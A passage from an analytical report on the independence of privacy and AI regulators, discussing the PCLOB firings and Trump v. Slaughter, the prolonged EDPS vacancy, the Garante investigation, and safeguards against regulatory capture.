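In January 2025 President Trump removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether US intelligence programs infringe on people's liberties. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had received emails the day after the inauguration asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, lost their posts and sued. The removals left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum. Williams said the board was continuing with a limited "sub-quorum" workload, Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) reported.

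In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, ruled the two removals illegal and ordered the board to take LeBlanc and Felten back. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that Congress had given the members no clear protection from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) also gave a democratic argument for the president's side, reasoning that wrongly shielding such appointees would "sever a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". The Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument from Germany.

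The appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove the officials who exercise it. The dissenters answered that no clause in the Constitution deals with removal and that independent agencies date from 1887.

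The FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The privacy board mostly investigates the government and gives advice, so its former members can argue that the ruling does not cover them. The government's appeal was apparently still open in November 2026, when James urged the court to protect the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

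The removals clearly meet the intent and action part of the test, because the president ordered them. The result is closer to disablement than to capture, because a board without a quorum can publish few reports, even ones that suit the government.

After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the leaders of an American regulator with a veto over agencies' AI systems at will, because such a regulator would almost certainly exercise executive power. It would then not be independent in the sense that European law requires. An advisory body would have weaker powers but a better chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum before an agency acts. This would restrain a commission that a president wanted to use, but it would make a watchdog easier to disable, because a president could stop its work by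 dismissing enough members.

### The vacancy at the EDPS

The EU institutions that the EDPS supervises also choose its head. The Commission draws up a shortlist, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must then agree on a candidate. The five-year term of the incumbent, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, ended in December 2024. After hearings in January 2025, a parliamentary committee voted for Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, while the member states backed a second term for Wiewiórowski.

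*Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a think tank and a group of privacy scholars objected that appointing Gencarelli to head the regulator would violate its independence. He had spent 12 years managing data protection work at the Commission, one of the main bodies he would supervise, and all previous heads had come from national regulators. That experience also qualified him for the job, and having worked for the Commission does not prove he would be biased towards it. In a separate complaint, reported by Computer Weekly, the complainants criticized the Commission for drawing up the list of candidates in secret and argued that it should not consider its own current employees.

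The Commission answered that the procedure has no deadline and that the current head stays until a successor takes over. In January 2026 a senior EDPS official said that the choice mattered for the office's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026, *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*). Wiewiórowski told Parliament in May that 2025 had been "yet another year of this prolonged term". At the start of December 2026 the EDPS website still listed him as Supervisor, two years after his term expired.

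An acting head who wants a second term has a reason to please the institutions that will decide on it. Yet the EDPS inspected Europol in July 2025, during the deadlock, and issued 29 recommendations. It may have been softer elsewhere, but nobody has documented this. The deadlock is also evidence against the idea that a single government interest controls the appointment, since the two sides want different people.

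The uncertainty may itself be harmful. Kelber (2026), Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, wrote in October that this was how to damage supposedly independent supervisory authorities. He was glad that German law had limited his own time as caretaker commissioner to six months.

### The investigation of the Garante

In January 2026, finance police searched the Garante's offices while Rome prosecutors investigated its four board members on suspicion of embezzlement and corruption. One member resigned within days, denying any wrongdoing. An investigation does not establish guilt, and misusing an authority's money would be a different kind of wrongdoing from serving the government's interests.

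An earlier episode is more relevant to capture. In autumn 2025 the investigative television program *Report* filmed a member of the Garante's board entering the headquarters of Brothers of Italy, the prime minister's party. The next day the Garante fined the public broadcaster RAI €150,000 over a *Report* broadcast about a former culture minister. The board member said he had gone to the headquarters to discuss a book.

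The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that the party asked for the fine or that his vote decided it. Parliament had elected the whole board in 2020, when Brothers of Italy was in opposition, so the present government had not filled it with allies. Investigators could compare the fine with the Garante's treatment of similar broadcasts about opposition politicians. The affair may still have hurt the Garante's standing while it was asking the government for responsibility for high-risk AI.

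### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A separate budget line makes cuts to a regulator's funding visible, although parliament may still give it too little. If a regulator's €10 million sits inside a justice ministry's budget, officials can reduce it to €8 million without parliament noticing. FRA recommends that member states consider separate lines, and that regulators decide how to spend what they receive. Spain's authority already drafts its own budget proposal, but it negotiates the amount with the tax ministry, which itself holds data on most of the population. FRA relied on interviews and did not compare how regulators behave under different budget rules.

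Fixed terms protect regulators from dismissal, but they also give governments more reason to appoint friendly ones. The political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied about 700 senior appointments to regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency had more legal independence. This suggests that lawmakers who protect a post should also prevent a single party from choosing who fills it, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament. The study does not show that the appointees with party ties favored the government afterwards.

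The end of a regulator's term also needs rules. The GDPR lets each country decide whether to allow reappointment, and a single, longer term would remove the hope of it. To prevent a deadlock like the one at the EDPS, lawmakers could limit the caretaker period, as Germany does, and let the regulator's deputy take over when that period ends.

Publishing opinions helps outsiders recognize capture, because they can compare how a regulator treats a ministry and a company with similar systems. It may also strengthen the regulator. One of FRA's interviewees said the government mostly accepted the authority's suggestions only to avoid a public outcry, after the media picked up its concerns. The ICO's missing notes show why a regulator should also record its reasons for not acting, in a classified record if necessary.

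Limits on job moves have the weakest support. The GDPR requires national rules on which jobs are incompatible with a regulator's duties during and after the term, but Dal Bó's mixed findings give little guidance on how strict those rules should be. Authorities already struggle to hire, and one official told FRA that it was hard to find a specialist without links to the field. A two-year ban on government jobs for every departing analyst would probably drive away the people who could find the flaw in the housing model. Applying the ban only to the regulator's head would deter far fewer specialists and would still cover the person a minister has most reason to tempt with a job.
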